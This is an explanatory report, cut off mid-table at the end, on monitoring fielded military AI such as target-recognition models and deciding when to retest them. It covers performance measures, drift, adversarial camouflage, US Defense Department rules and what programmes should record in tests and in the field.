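# Monitoring Military AI After Fielding and Deciding When to Test It Again

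## Why test results for a military AI system can stop applying

A *fielded* military AI system is one that its developers have handed to military units for operational use. Monitoring it means checking whether it still performs as it did in its tests and deciding when to test it again. Before the handover, testers measure how well one version of the software works in a limited set of places with a limited set of users. Afterwards, engineers update the software, units use the system in new places and for new jobs, and opponents look for ways to defeat it. After enough of these changes, the original test report may no longer describe the system in use.

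The United States has published the most detailed guidance on the problem, and Pentagon policy requires several offices to monitor fielded systems for changes that call for more testing.

### Models and the systems around them

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Developers collect many examples and run a training procedure that corrects the model when its output is wrong. Each correction adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model for recognising objects in images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and most of them have no straightforward interpretation.

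To build a vehicle detector, people mark the vehicles in thousands of pictures. These marks are the *ground truth*, the correct answers established independently of the model. After training, the model can take a new picture and draw boxes around the objects it classes as vehicles. No programmer wrote a rule for what a truck looks like, so reviewers cannot read one to judge whether it will hold in snow. Most of the evidence has to come from running the model on pictures taken in snow.

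The model is only one component of a military AI system. A camera supplies the images, other software resizes or compresses them, a processor runs the model, and a screen shows the detections to a person who decides how to respond. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes such a system in the Army's V Corps. The Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform, flags objects such as enemy vehicles in surveillance video so that analysts don't have to watch all of it.

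Any of these components can alter the result. A dirty lens alone may make a model less effective. Engineers often shrink or convert a model to fit the processor on a particular aircraft, and the modified model may behave differently from the laboratory version. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI, therefore requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its operators. A good score for the model alone is weaker evidence than a good result from this combined test. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

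In this fictional example, a surveillance drone carries a model that marks vehicles in the video, and an operator on the ground decides which of the marked vehicles to report. The parts and people are the same as in a real system.

### The tests before fielding

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional sequence of tests. In *developmental tests*, engineers test components and then their integration to find out whether the design meets its technical specification and the contract. For aircraft, these tests centre on safety of flight. In the *operational test* that follows, typical users operate the whole system under conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers judge whether those users can accomplish the mission with it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation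 (the *operational test director*) sets policy for operational tests and oversees them.

If a system fails its operational test, it goes back to developmental testing; otherwise it goes to the units. The Air Force then declares an initial operating capability when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. Full operating capability follows, sometimes several years later, and marks the end of testing and development.

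The developer trains a model on one set of examples and tunes it on another. Testers judge the model's operational performance on a third set, the *independent test dataset*, which they withhold from the developer. A developer who had those examples could tune the model to them, and the score would then be a poor guide to performance on new cases. The Department of Defense also requires the withheld set to contain examples unlike the training data, so that testers can see how the model performs as conditions change.

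This sequence should leave a baseline and an operating envelope. The *baseline* is the record of which version the testers examined, under which conditions and with what results. The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions, targets and uses for which there is test evidence. If the invented drone flew only over dry farmland in its tests, a forest in winter is outside its operating envelope, even if the manufacturer claims the drone works there.

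The National Academies say the test sequence has served most Air Force weapons well for some 70 years but conclude that it fails for AI. It fails because AI models need maintenance more often than aircraft, which also change after fielding. Developers have to keep training, evaluating and retraining models as operating conditions shift, and a sequence with a final milestone does not allow for that.

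### What the scores measure

Two measures recur in tests of detection models. *Recall* is the share of real targets that the model detects. *Precision* is the share of the model's detections that are real targets. With hits, misses and false detections counted against ground truth:

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false detections)

Suppose a model searches aerial photographs containing 20 parked aircraft. It finds 16 of them, misses 4, and also marks 8 sheds and trucks as aircraft. Its recall is 16 ÷ 20, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 16 ÷ 24, or 67 per cent. The table shows two variations on these made-up counts.

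| Case | Real aircraft | Hits | Misses | False detections | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| Same photographs, model set to mark more doubtful objects | 20 | 19 | 1 | 31 | 95% | 38% |
| Different photographs with fewer aircraft, original setting | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 80% | 33% |

A more permissive setting raises recall but lowers precision. The better setting depends on the mission, and the Department of Defense advises testers to check that developers have weighted the two measures as commanders would. The bottom row matters more for fielded systems. The same model finds the same share of the aircraft and makes the same number of false detections, but its precision halves because there are fewer aircraft to find. A precision figure from a test range crowded with targets can therefore mislead a unit that patrols an almost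 empty area.

The press often reports *accuracy*, the share of all answers that are correct, but it is often less useful than other measures. The guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent. It would be right 99.99999 per cent of the time but useless, because it would miss every attack.

### Why testers cannot cover every case

No test programme tries every situation. Aircraft testers fly at selected speeds and altitudes and infer what happens in between. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, this inference is sound only if testers can describe the range in which the system will operate, interpolate between the points they tested, and extrapolate beyond them. They can usually do all three for aircraft, because performance mostly changes smoothly and physics predicts the exceptions. For example, engineers know that an aircraft's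 behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound, so they run extra tests there.

No comparable theory exists for most machine-learning models. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and a model may perform poorly at scattered points inside the tested range as well as at its edges. Standard statistical test designs assume a continuous response between test points, so they tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

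An experimental Air Force target recogniser illustrates how large the problem can be. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson recounted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) that the program did well in perfect conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy was about 25 per cent, but its confidence rating was 90 per cent. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, it is unclear which of them caused the poor performance. The case does show that a model's stated confidence can remain high when the model fails.

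The guidebook also argues that because developers expect to keep retraining these models, "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". Retraining is less predictable than an ordinary software repair because training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. A retrained version of the hypothetical drone's model might find more vehicles overall but miss a type of truck that the old version found, and an average score would hide the loss. Test results for the old version are a reason to expect similar results from the new one, but they don't measure how the new one performs.

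Two techniques could fill the gaps between live tests, but both have limits. Simulation lets testers run thousands of cases that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, but a simulated scene may lack a detail the model depends on, possibly without anyone knowing that the detail matters. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program cannot enter a given hazardous state. The guidebook cites a tool that proved safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. Networks of that size are useful in some safety-critical applications but are far smaller than the largest models.

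A test is still good evidence about the version and conditions it sampled, and some evidence about similar ones, but nobody can say in advance how similar they must be for the results to apply. The department therefore asks evaluators for conclusions that also hold for untested conditions and even untested versions, which requires more kinds of evidence than one round of tests can supply.

### Four ways a result expires

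A test result can stop applying because the system, its environment or its use changes, or because an adversary adapts. Separating these causes is useful in practice because a programme learns of each in a different way. It should be able to find a software update in its own records, but it needs data from the field to notice a new environment. The unit operating the system may be the only one that knows about a new use, and an adversary will try to hide a countermeasure.

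The system itself can change quickly, as the US Navy has shown. Its uncrewed underwater vehicles carry models that detect targets, and the Navy worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, to retrain those models faster. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that at an exercise in autumn 2023 they cut the time for an update from six months to a few days. Verdict quoted Commander Eli Ford, an assistant programme manager, as saying that developers had trained the new models against "an expanded threat environment". That is a good reason to update, but faster retraining also lets a programme produce many versions in the time it once took to produce one. A test schedule built around two updates a year would leave most of them untested. Less visible changes, such as a new sensor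 or an update to neighbouring software, also matter.

Test results can stop applying when a system's surroundings change, even if nobody modifies the system. The National Academies say deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. According to Pentagon data from 2024 that Air Force Times cited in March 2026, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure was less than 30 per cent. These figures compare conditions within one period and may not describe the current version, but a unit that relied on the overall figure through a foggy month would have expected at least twice the accuracy it got. Location can matter as much as weather. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a Navy request for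 research proposals, describes target-recognition software designed for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In coastal waters, marine life creates clutter that the software cannot distinguish from targets. Specialists use the word *drift* for change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that may degrade its performance.

Maven is another example of a change of use. Its first product, in 2017, was an algorithm that identified objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, to spare analysts a tedious job. A week into its combat trials, it recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. By 2026, according to Air Force Times, Maven combined drone video with satellite, radar and signals data, classified targets, recommended weapons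 and generated strike packages. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, it generated hundreds of strike coordinates, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

The software had also changed greatly in those nine years, so the new use was not the only difference. But even if the software had stayed the same, the early score would be weak evidence of how well it would do the later job. A false detection in 2017 took up some of an analyst's time. When the software is used to prepare a strike, a false detection can contribute to an attack on the wrong object, and the person checking it may have far less time than the analysts in the original trial. An operational test measures people and software together, so a new pace of work can invalidate its result even if the model hasn't changed.

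Adversaries change the conditions on purpose. Satellite images from August 2023 showed tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Russian bomber at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse incoming weapons that match their view of a target against stored images. The Defense Post quoted her as saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no figure for the effect. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets when they use ordinary camouflage. This is an estimate from experience, though a manufacturer has little commercial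 reason to understate how well the technology works.

Unlike the weather, an opponent can discover what the model misses and produce more of it, so a score averaged over ordinary conditions may greatly overstate performance in battle. Developers can retrain the model on disguised targets, as the Navy does when threat tactics change, but the retrained model is a new version that needs its own test results.

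## What the rules require and who is responsible

In the United States, two Department of Defense documents divide up the work of noticing when a fielded system has changed and ordering new tests. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons and gives duties to senior offices. Manual 5000.101, which the operational test director issued in December 2024, covers AI-enabled systems more broadly and gives tasks to programme managers and testers. Neither document sets a figure for how far performance may fall before a programme has to test again.

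### Duties under Directive 3000.09

The directive's monitoring duties apply to both classes of weapon it covers, regardless of how a service buys the weapon or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee the programme. An *autonomous weapon system*, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track, identify and prioritise them.

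| Office | Duties that bear on fielded weapons | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test director | Sets standards for data collection after fielding and for monitoring and assessment by programmes; coordinates with the next two offices on monitoring | 2.5.c, 2.5.d |
| Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Coordinates with the operational test director and the owning service on monitoring | 2.3.h |
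| Head of the owning service or agency, or of Special Operations Command | Tests any changes after the initial operational test; provides for monitoring | 2.9.b(2), 2.9.b(3) |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Monitors and evaluates the AI in these weapons and advises the Secretary of Defense; issues guidance on testing it | 2.8.a, 2.8.d |
| Combatant commanders, who run operations | Use weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification | 2.12.a |

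Paragraphs 2.3.h, 2.5.d and 2.9.b(3) describe the same monitoring in nearly the same words. The owning service must "provide for monitoring to identify and address" changes in the design or the operational environment that require more testing, and the other two offices coordinate with it, so the service is mainly responsible. Paragraph 2.5.c separately makes the operational test director responsible for writing the standards that every programme's data collection and monitoring should meet. A service can set up monitoring without those standards, but then nobody outside the programme has a common measure for judging it.

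The monitoring has a narrow purpose, which is to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorised parties. An *unintended engagement* is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This purpose plainly covers a model that starts to mistake tractors for tanks, but less clearly covers one that starts to miss half of the tanks, because the weapon becomes less useful without necessarily hitting anything it shouldn't. The directive's test section also has the wider aim that weapons function as anticipated, so a service could reasonably monitor for both problems, but the monitoring paragraphs stress unintended engagements.

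These paragraphs also name changes in design and environment but not changes in use. For some autonomous weapons, a senior review before fielding covers changes in use. In that review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" for changes in operational environment, data inputs and use. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems supervised by an operator do not need this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the general monitoring duty.

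According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the department moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, after it had written the directive. The officer had reported to the deputy secretary. Of the three central offices in the table, only the operational test director is now outside the under secretary's organisation, so that director's standards matter more as an independent check.

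### Systems outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters most for monitoring, because much military AI finds or sorts possible targets for people who then use a separate weapon.

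The invented surveillance drone carries no weapon, so the directive does not cover it, even if an artillery unit fires at vehicles that its operator reports. If engineers fitted a missile to the drone without changing the model, the drone would become at least a semi-autonomous weapon and all the monitoring duties would apply. In both cases, the model would make the same errors, and an error could lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

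Software such as Maven raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating a *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would require redefining autonomous weapons and changing regulation. Outsiders cannot easily check what the department currently counts as an autonomous weapon. It has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

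### Monitoring under Manual 5000.101

The manual closes much of this gap because it covers the AI-enabled systems that the Department of Defense acquires, whether or not they carry weapons. It would cover the invented drone. The manual focuses on models trained on examples with correct answers, and for now it excludes generative AI.

Each programme sets out in a test strategy how it will evaluate the system. Paragraph 4.1.a(11) requires this strategy to include a *monitoring plan* for noticing and dealing with changes in design or environment that may call for more testing. Paragraph 4.1.a(9) also requires it to include the measures of performance that testers will need to evaluate again in service, because new sensors, data feeds or threats may alter them. A programme should therefore consider monitoring while it plans its first tests. This can also save money, since designing a data recorder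 into an aircraft usually costs less than adding one later.

The programme manager, the official who runs the system's development and purchase, must prepare a plan for maintaining the system after deployment. Under paragraph 3.7.a(3), this plan includes the criteria, or *re-test triggers*, that will prompt further operational tests and reports on performance. The manager must also examine whether the programme can build data pipelines to update the model as missions change, and make sure that testers have the developer's datasets, the trained models and the legal rights to use them. Without those rights, a tester might see that performance had fallen but be unable to compare the new conditions with the training data.

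The services' operational test agencies, which are separate from the developer, have related duties:

- Under paragraph 3.3.c, they support the evaluation of any change in how well the system does its job, including changes that come from deliberate model updates or from model drift.
- Under paragraph 4.3.b(5), they and the organisations that run live-fire tests support monitoring of the fielded system. The examples include automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
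- Under paragraph 4.3.b(6), the same organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift".

The manual goes further than the directive in one respect, because its evaluations cover operational effectiveness. A model that began to miss real targets would clearly be a concern even if it never caused an unintended attack. However, the manual assigns tasks to acquisition executives, programme managers and test organisations, but none to the units that use the system. A monitoring plan still needs a way for those units to report new uses, and the programme manager has to arrange that without a specific instruction.

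Central supervision also varies. Programmes on the operational test director's oversight list must submit their test documents for central review and approval, and the director must approve any departure from the manual. A small programme outside the list still has to write a monitoring plan, but it may have no central reviewer to tell the service if the plan is too weak.

### What the manual leaves open

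The manual does not specify which data every fielded system must record. A programme could keep all of the drone's video, or only the frames in which the model marked a vehicle. Keeping only those frames would save storage but hide the vehicles that the model missed. The manual also does not set an interval between checks, define "timely" or specify how much drift obliges a programme to test again.

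The room this leaves can be large. Suppose that two services buy the invented drone, that recall starts at 85 per cent in both fleets and falls by one percentage point a month, and that each fleet encounters 200 real vehicles a month. The first service checks recall every month and has set a five-point fall as its trigger. The second looks at performance once a year. One percentage point of recall is 2 vehicles a month, so by the time its trigger forces a re-test the first service has missed this many more vehicles than it would have at the original recall:

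2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 30

By its annual review, the second service has missed:

2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 12) = 156

Both services could write plans that satisfy the manual's wording. The example also assumes that they can measure recall in the field, which is difficult because nobody automatically learns which vehicles the model missed.

The manual therefore implements only part of paragraph 2.5.c of the directive. It requires every programme to plan its monitoring and choose its triggers, but lets each programme decide what data to collect.

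A more detailed standard may follow from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including methods for sustaining high-security systems, to the White House for review. The officials publish these methods only "where appropriate", so a standard with the missing figures could exist without being public.

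The memorandum also required the defence secretary, now titled Secretary of War, to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in late July. There was no public report of a revised directive by early December, although the department may have revised it without an announcement. This section describes the duties in the 2023 text. The manual may change too, because the memorandum requires the department to bring all its relevant guidance into line and review it annually.

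It is hard to predict whether a revision would strengthen monitoring. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a monitoring requirement could be treated as part of the testing or as one of the barriers. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the department to warn against a revision that shortened testing or reduced safeguards. Some members of Congress want to put parts of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Incident reports would help to show which systems had failed in service, but only after the failures that monitoring is meant to prevent.

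### Tailored triggers or a common minimum

The manual lets each programme choose its own triggers, which makes sense because errors have worse consequences in some systems than in others. If a surveillance model misses a truck, an analyst may find it an hour later, but if a ship's defensive system misses an incoming missile, the crew may not get another chance to stop it. A five-point fall in performance could therefore be tolerable for the surveillance model but an emergency for the ship's system.

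A uniform trigger could also force unnecessary re-tests. Precision can fall because there are fewer targets to find, as in the earlier aerial photograph example. A rule that required a full re-test after any ten-point fall would then send an unchanged model back to the test range, when the unit may only have needed a warning to expect more false detections. Equipment also imposes limits, since a small drone with a weak radio link cannot send back everything that a ground station can store.

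The science is also unsettled. Britain's military flight-safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, concluded in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) that it could not yet prescribe how to resolve certain problems in assuring AI, unless designers build protection into the surrounding system. If regulators fixed a number now, programmes might go on meeting it long after better methods appear. But the regulator was writing about how to verify AI software and quantify its risks, so its caution is a weaker reason against a rule on which facts to record.

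Some officials object to anything that adds delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The argument has some force against long reviews before fielding, but less against monitoring, because the unit already has the system by then. Good monitoring could even shorten the first round of tests, because a programme that can detect a failure quickly has less need to rule out every failure in advance.

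One argument for a common minimum standard is that programme managers have an incentive to set loose criteria for re-testing. They are responsible for cost and schedule as well as performance, and a re-test can add cost and delay. Under the manual, they also write the criteria that would trigger a re-test. Most may do this honestly, but loose criteria are easy to justify when there is no published standard to compare them with.

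Common records would also help with rare conditions. One drone fleet might fly over snow for only a few days a year and collect too few examples to judge how well its model works there. If several programmes recorded weather, location and software version in the same way, engineers could pool their cases. The programmes would have to agree on the format beforehand, because nobody can go back and record the conditions of past flights.

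A standard could require every programme to keep certain records, set a numerical trigger before fielding, name the official who decides on a re-test and give written reasons for any exemption, while letting each programme choose its own numbers. This would address most of the arguments on both sides, because those for tailoring are mostly against a common threshold and those for a minimum mostly concern records and procedure. Storage and staff time would cost money, and very small systems would need exemptions, but the standard would remove the worst of the discretion without applying the same figure to a surveillance drone and a missile defence. It would also fit paragraph 2.5.c, which calls for the director to set standards on data collection, not a universal pass mark.

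### Binding rules and advice

Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 bind the department's own organisations. Companies must comply only as far as their contracts require, which is why the manual directs testers to help shape those contracts. The directive and manual are internal policy, so the department can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. The presidential memorandum binds federal agencies in a similar way, and it expressly gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

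Other Pentagon texts on monitoring have less authority. The 2025 test guidebook only offers advice. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to trustworthy systems. The tenets include real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit office's review, told NPR that the memorandum is "not a department instruction", although the department has signalled that programmes should implement it.

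The line between binding rules and advice is less clear for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in them to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. One of those principles calls for testing and assurance across a system's life cycle. A weapon programme therefore has a binding reason to follow texts that would otherwise be closer to advice, though their wording is too general to settle how often it should check a model. For the unarmed drone, the firmest obligation remains the manual's requirement for a monitoring plan.

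### Britain, NATO and other states

Britain's main rules for all defence AI are in one Joint Service Publication, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Part 1 is a directive that the ministry describes as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The publication covers digital systems as well as robotic and autonomous ones, according to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A British version of the invented drone would therefore come under the same publication with or without a missile, which avoids the sharp boundary in the American directive.

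The British approach also treats monitoring as a stage in a system's life. *Principles into Practice*, a tool developed with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, refers project teams to the publication's section on life cycles. It lists monitoring among the stages that any life cycle should include, with teams regularly assessing performance, reporting incidents and malfunctions, and acting on what they learn. Acting on incidents usefully adds to the American emphasis on changes in design and environment, because a malfunction may be the first sign of a change that nobody had noticed. However, the list is only advice, because the tool is meant to prompt discussion within project teams.

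Britain publishes less detail than the United States. Part 2 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public, according to the same tool's *Supporting Resources*. Outsiders can therefore trace monitoring duties to named offices and specific paragraphs in American rules more easily than they can see how a British team is supposed to assess its risks. This does not show that British programmes monitor their systems less well.

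NATO's principles for AI, which date from 2021 and were revised in 2024, are more general. As quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, they call for clear human responsibility and for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's ethical principles. They require somebody to answer for a system but do not specify what a programme must record or when it must test again. The member states own most of the alliance's weapons and test them under national rules, so an allied force could contain two similar systems with quite different re-test triggers.

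International talks on autonomous weapons have focused on human control. The Cove reports that 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control" in September 2025, and that Australia did not join it. Human control and monitoring protect against different failures. For example, an operator may approve every strike but still rely on a model last tested before the enemy changed its camouflage.

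## Choosing what to record at test and in the field

Monitoring compares how a system performs now with how it performed in its tests, so a programme needs records of both. American rules leave the programme to decide most of what to record. It has to decide before fielding, while the test team is still together, the contract can still be negotiated and engineers can still build a recorder into the aircraft.

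### What the baseline should contain

With a good baseline, an engineer who was not at the operational test could work out years later what the testers examined and run part of the test again. An overall score is too little for this. A baseline for the invented surveillance drone should contain:

- the model and the software around it, with the version of each
- the camera, lens and processor, with settings such as resolution and compression
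- the *decision threshold*, the lowest confidence at which the model marks an object as a vehicle
- the operating envelope, including the terrain, weather, altitudes, vehicle types and uses that the testers covered
- the hits, misses and false detections in each condition
- a *reference sample* of images from the test, with the model's output for each one

A version number alone can mislead, because engineers may convert a model for a new processor and keep the old number. The programme can avoid this confusion by storing the exact file and its *hash*, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anybody alters the file.

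The decision threshold belongs in the baseline because units may change it. If testers set it at 0.5 and a unit later raises it to 0.7 to reduce false detections, the drone will miss more vehicles. An analyst who doesn't have the original setting could mistake the extra misses for a fault in the model.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to state when and how often developers train each model, including whether they train it during a test. Plans must also separate real data from synthetic data, such as computer-generated images. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist in the department's Responsible AI toolkit, prompts teams to keep a *traceability matrix*, a table that links each version of a model to its test results. This table should keep people from citing version 3's results as evidence for version 4.

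Results for old versions are still useful. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental tests advises programmes to keep test data from a system's entire development, and notes that this history indicates how much the system's behaviour may change after an upgrade. If the drone's recall changed by four percentage points at each of its last three retrainings, the programme has good reason to expect a noticeable change at the next one.

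### Results for each condition

Suppose the invented drone's operational test included 1,000 vehicles in three types of terrain, and the programme requires an overall recall of at least 85 per cent.

| Terrain | Vehicles | Hits | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 700 | 658 | 42 | 94% |
| Urban | 200 | 176 | 24 | 88% |
| Desert | 100 | 66 | 34 | 66% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

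The drone passes with an average of 90 per cent, but it finds only about two-thirds of the vehicles in the desert. The average is still high because seven in ten of the test vehicles were in temperate terrain. Desert is inside the operating envelope because the drone was tested there, even though it performed badly. The baseline should therefore give a result for every condition in the envelope, so that no unit assumes a condition is safe because it was tested.

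The overall figure also depends on the mix of terrain. Outside the desert, the drone found 834 of 900 vehicles, or 92.7 per cent. If *d* is the share of vehicles that a unit meets in the desert, and the rest are divided between temperate and urban terrain as in the test, the unit should expect:

recall = 92.7% × (1 − *d*) + 66% × *d*

At the test's mix, where *d* is 10 per cent, this gives a recall of 90 per cent. Recall drops below the required 85 per cent once *d* passes about 29 per cent. A unit could therefore move south and fall short of the requirement with the same model, camera and settings that passed the test. A programme that had kept only the overall score would see the decline but could not explain it.

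Counts show how precise each percentage is. Because the test included only 100 desert vehicles, the drone's true recall in that kind of desert could plausibly be from 56 to 75 per cent. The range for temperate terrain is 92 to 96 per cent. (These are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals that treat each vehicle as a separate trial.) A later result of 60 per cent in the desert would therefore be weak evidence of a decline, but 85 per cent in temperate terrain, over about as many vehicles as in the test, would be strong evidence.

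Terrain is only one way to divide the results. Three types of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and four classes of vehicle make 72 combinations, with an average of 14 test vehicles in each. Most of those groups would be too small to give a useful score. The programme doesn't have to choose how to divide the results in advance if it stores a separate row for each vehicle, with its type, terrain, weather, time and result. Analysts can then group the rows as later problems require.

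Engineers can use the reference sample to repeat part of the test with little effort. They feed the stored images to a drone in service and compare its output with the stored output. If the two differ by more than the processor's normal variation, somebody has probably changed the software, settings or hardware without recording it. Analysts can also compare the sample with recent images from the field to see whether the model now receives different inputs. Many people will need copies of the sample, so testers should not take it from the test data they withhold from the developer.

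### Data cards and model cards

A *data card* is a document that describes a dataset, and a *model card* is one that describes a trained model. Manual 5000.101 requires a programme's test strategy to include both. Developers usually write them, because they know where the data came from and what they did to it.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends that a data card give the data's source, the purpose and date of collection, and a description of the items and their labels, with examples. The card should also list every transformation of the data, including synthetic additions, and any known limitations. The drone's data card might show that the developers collected all their training images between April and September and that 2 per cent of them came from deserts. Testers who read this would know before their first flight to examine the drone's performance closely in deserts and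 in winter.

The model card describes the model's intended use, how developers evaluated it, its results in relevant conditions and its known shortcomings. For the drone, it should report the 66 per cent recall in the desert. It should also state that the developers intended the model to help an operator report vehicles, so that a unit considering another use, such as guiding a weapon, can see that the tests did not cover that use.

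Cards are limited as evidence because the developer writes them and nobody can rerun a test from a summary. The guidebook reasonably treats a detailed model card as a good sign about a contractor, but a well-written card may still describe an earlier version of the model. Pomales (2025), of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, advises programmes to update their data, model and evaluation cards during development. The Responsible AI checklist includes this work among the activities that a programme and its supplier should budget for. After fielding, a simple safeguard would be to refuse any new version of the model whose card does not list the model file's hash.

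### The independent test dataset

Manual 5000.101 provides for a shared test dataset and an independent one. The shared dataset lets testers and the developer measure the finished model in the same way. Testers withhold the independent dataset from the developer, and it has no items in common with the shared dataset or the developer's training and tuning data. It should represent realistic missions and include some faulty or misleading inputs. The programme manager sets up a *trusted agent* with the test organisations to help them build and look after the test data.

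A developer who had the independent dataset could tune a model to it without training on it or meaning to cheat. Suppose the developer produces 20 versions of the drone's model, each of which would find 66 per cent of vehicles in the desert over the long run. The developer scores all 20 on the same 100 desert vehicles and keeps the best. If the versions make their errors independently, the one it keeps will score about 75 per cent on average, by luck. Real versions tend to make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the score would still overstate how well the chosen version will do in service.

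Civilian policy has a similar rule. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), government-wide guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget states that data for independent evaluations should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use.

Training and test data can be too similar even when they share no files. Two frames of drone video taken a fifth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a model trained on one may score well on the other because it was trained on nearly the same image. The programme should therefore assign whole flights, and preferably whole locations, to one dataset or another. Test data can also be too unfamiliar. The guidebook warns that testers may learn little when a model fails on very dissimilar data, so they need a range of cases between the familiar and the very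 unfamiliar.

The independent dataset has to grow because units will meet conditions that the original test left out. Manual 5000.101 calls for the dataset to become more comprehensive over time, with enough cases for statistically significant results. It also calls for requirements and test plans to define that growth. The drone's dataset most obviously needs more desert vehicles. Increasing their number from 100 to 400 would roughly halve the width of the uncertainty range. After that, the testers might add snow, new types of vehicle and any camouflage the enemy has started to use.

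Adding cases to a test dataset makes scores harder to compare. Suppose that testers add 100 vehicles in snow and the unchanged model finds 70 of them. Its overall recall falls from 90 per cent to 88 per cent (970 ÷ 1,100), and a careless reader would conclude that the model had got worse. Testers can prevent this by numbering each edition of the dataset, keeping the original 1,000 vehicles as a fixed group and reporting results for the new cases separately.

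Testers and developers will also compete for the same field data. Developers want images of failures to train the model to avoid them, but once they have used an image, testers can no longer use it as an independent check. The trusted agent could reserve a random share of flights for testers, perhaps one in five, before anyone else looks at them. If testers later show a reserved image to the developer to explain a failure, they should move it to the shared dataset and find a replacement.

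### What to record in the field

After fielding, the programme needs records it can compare with the baseline. The table lists what the drone should record and the gap each item would leave if it were missing.

| Item | Question it helps to answer | What the programme cannot know without it |
|---|---|---|
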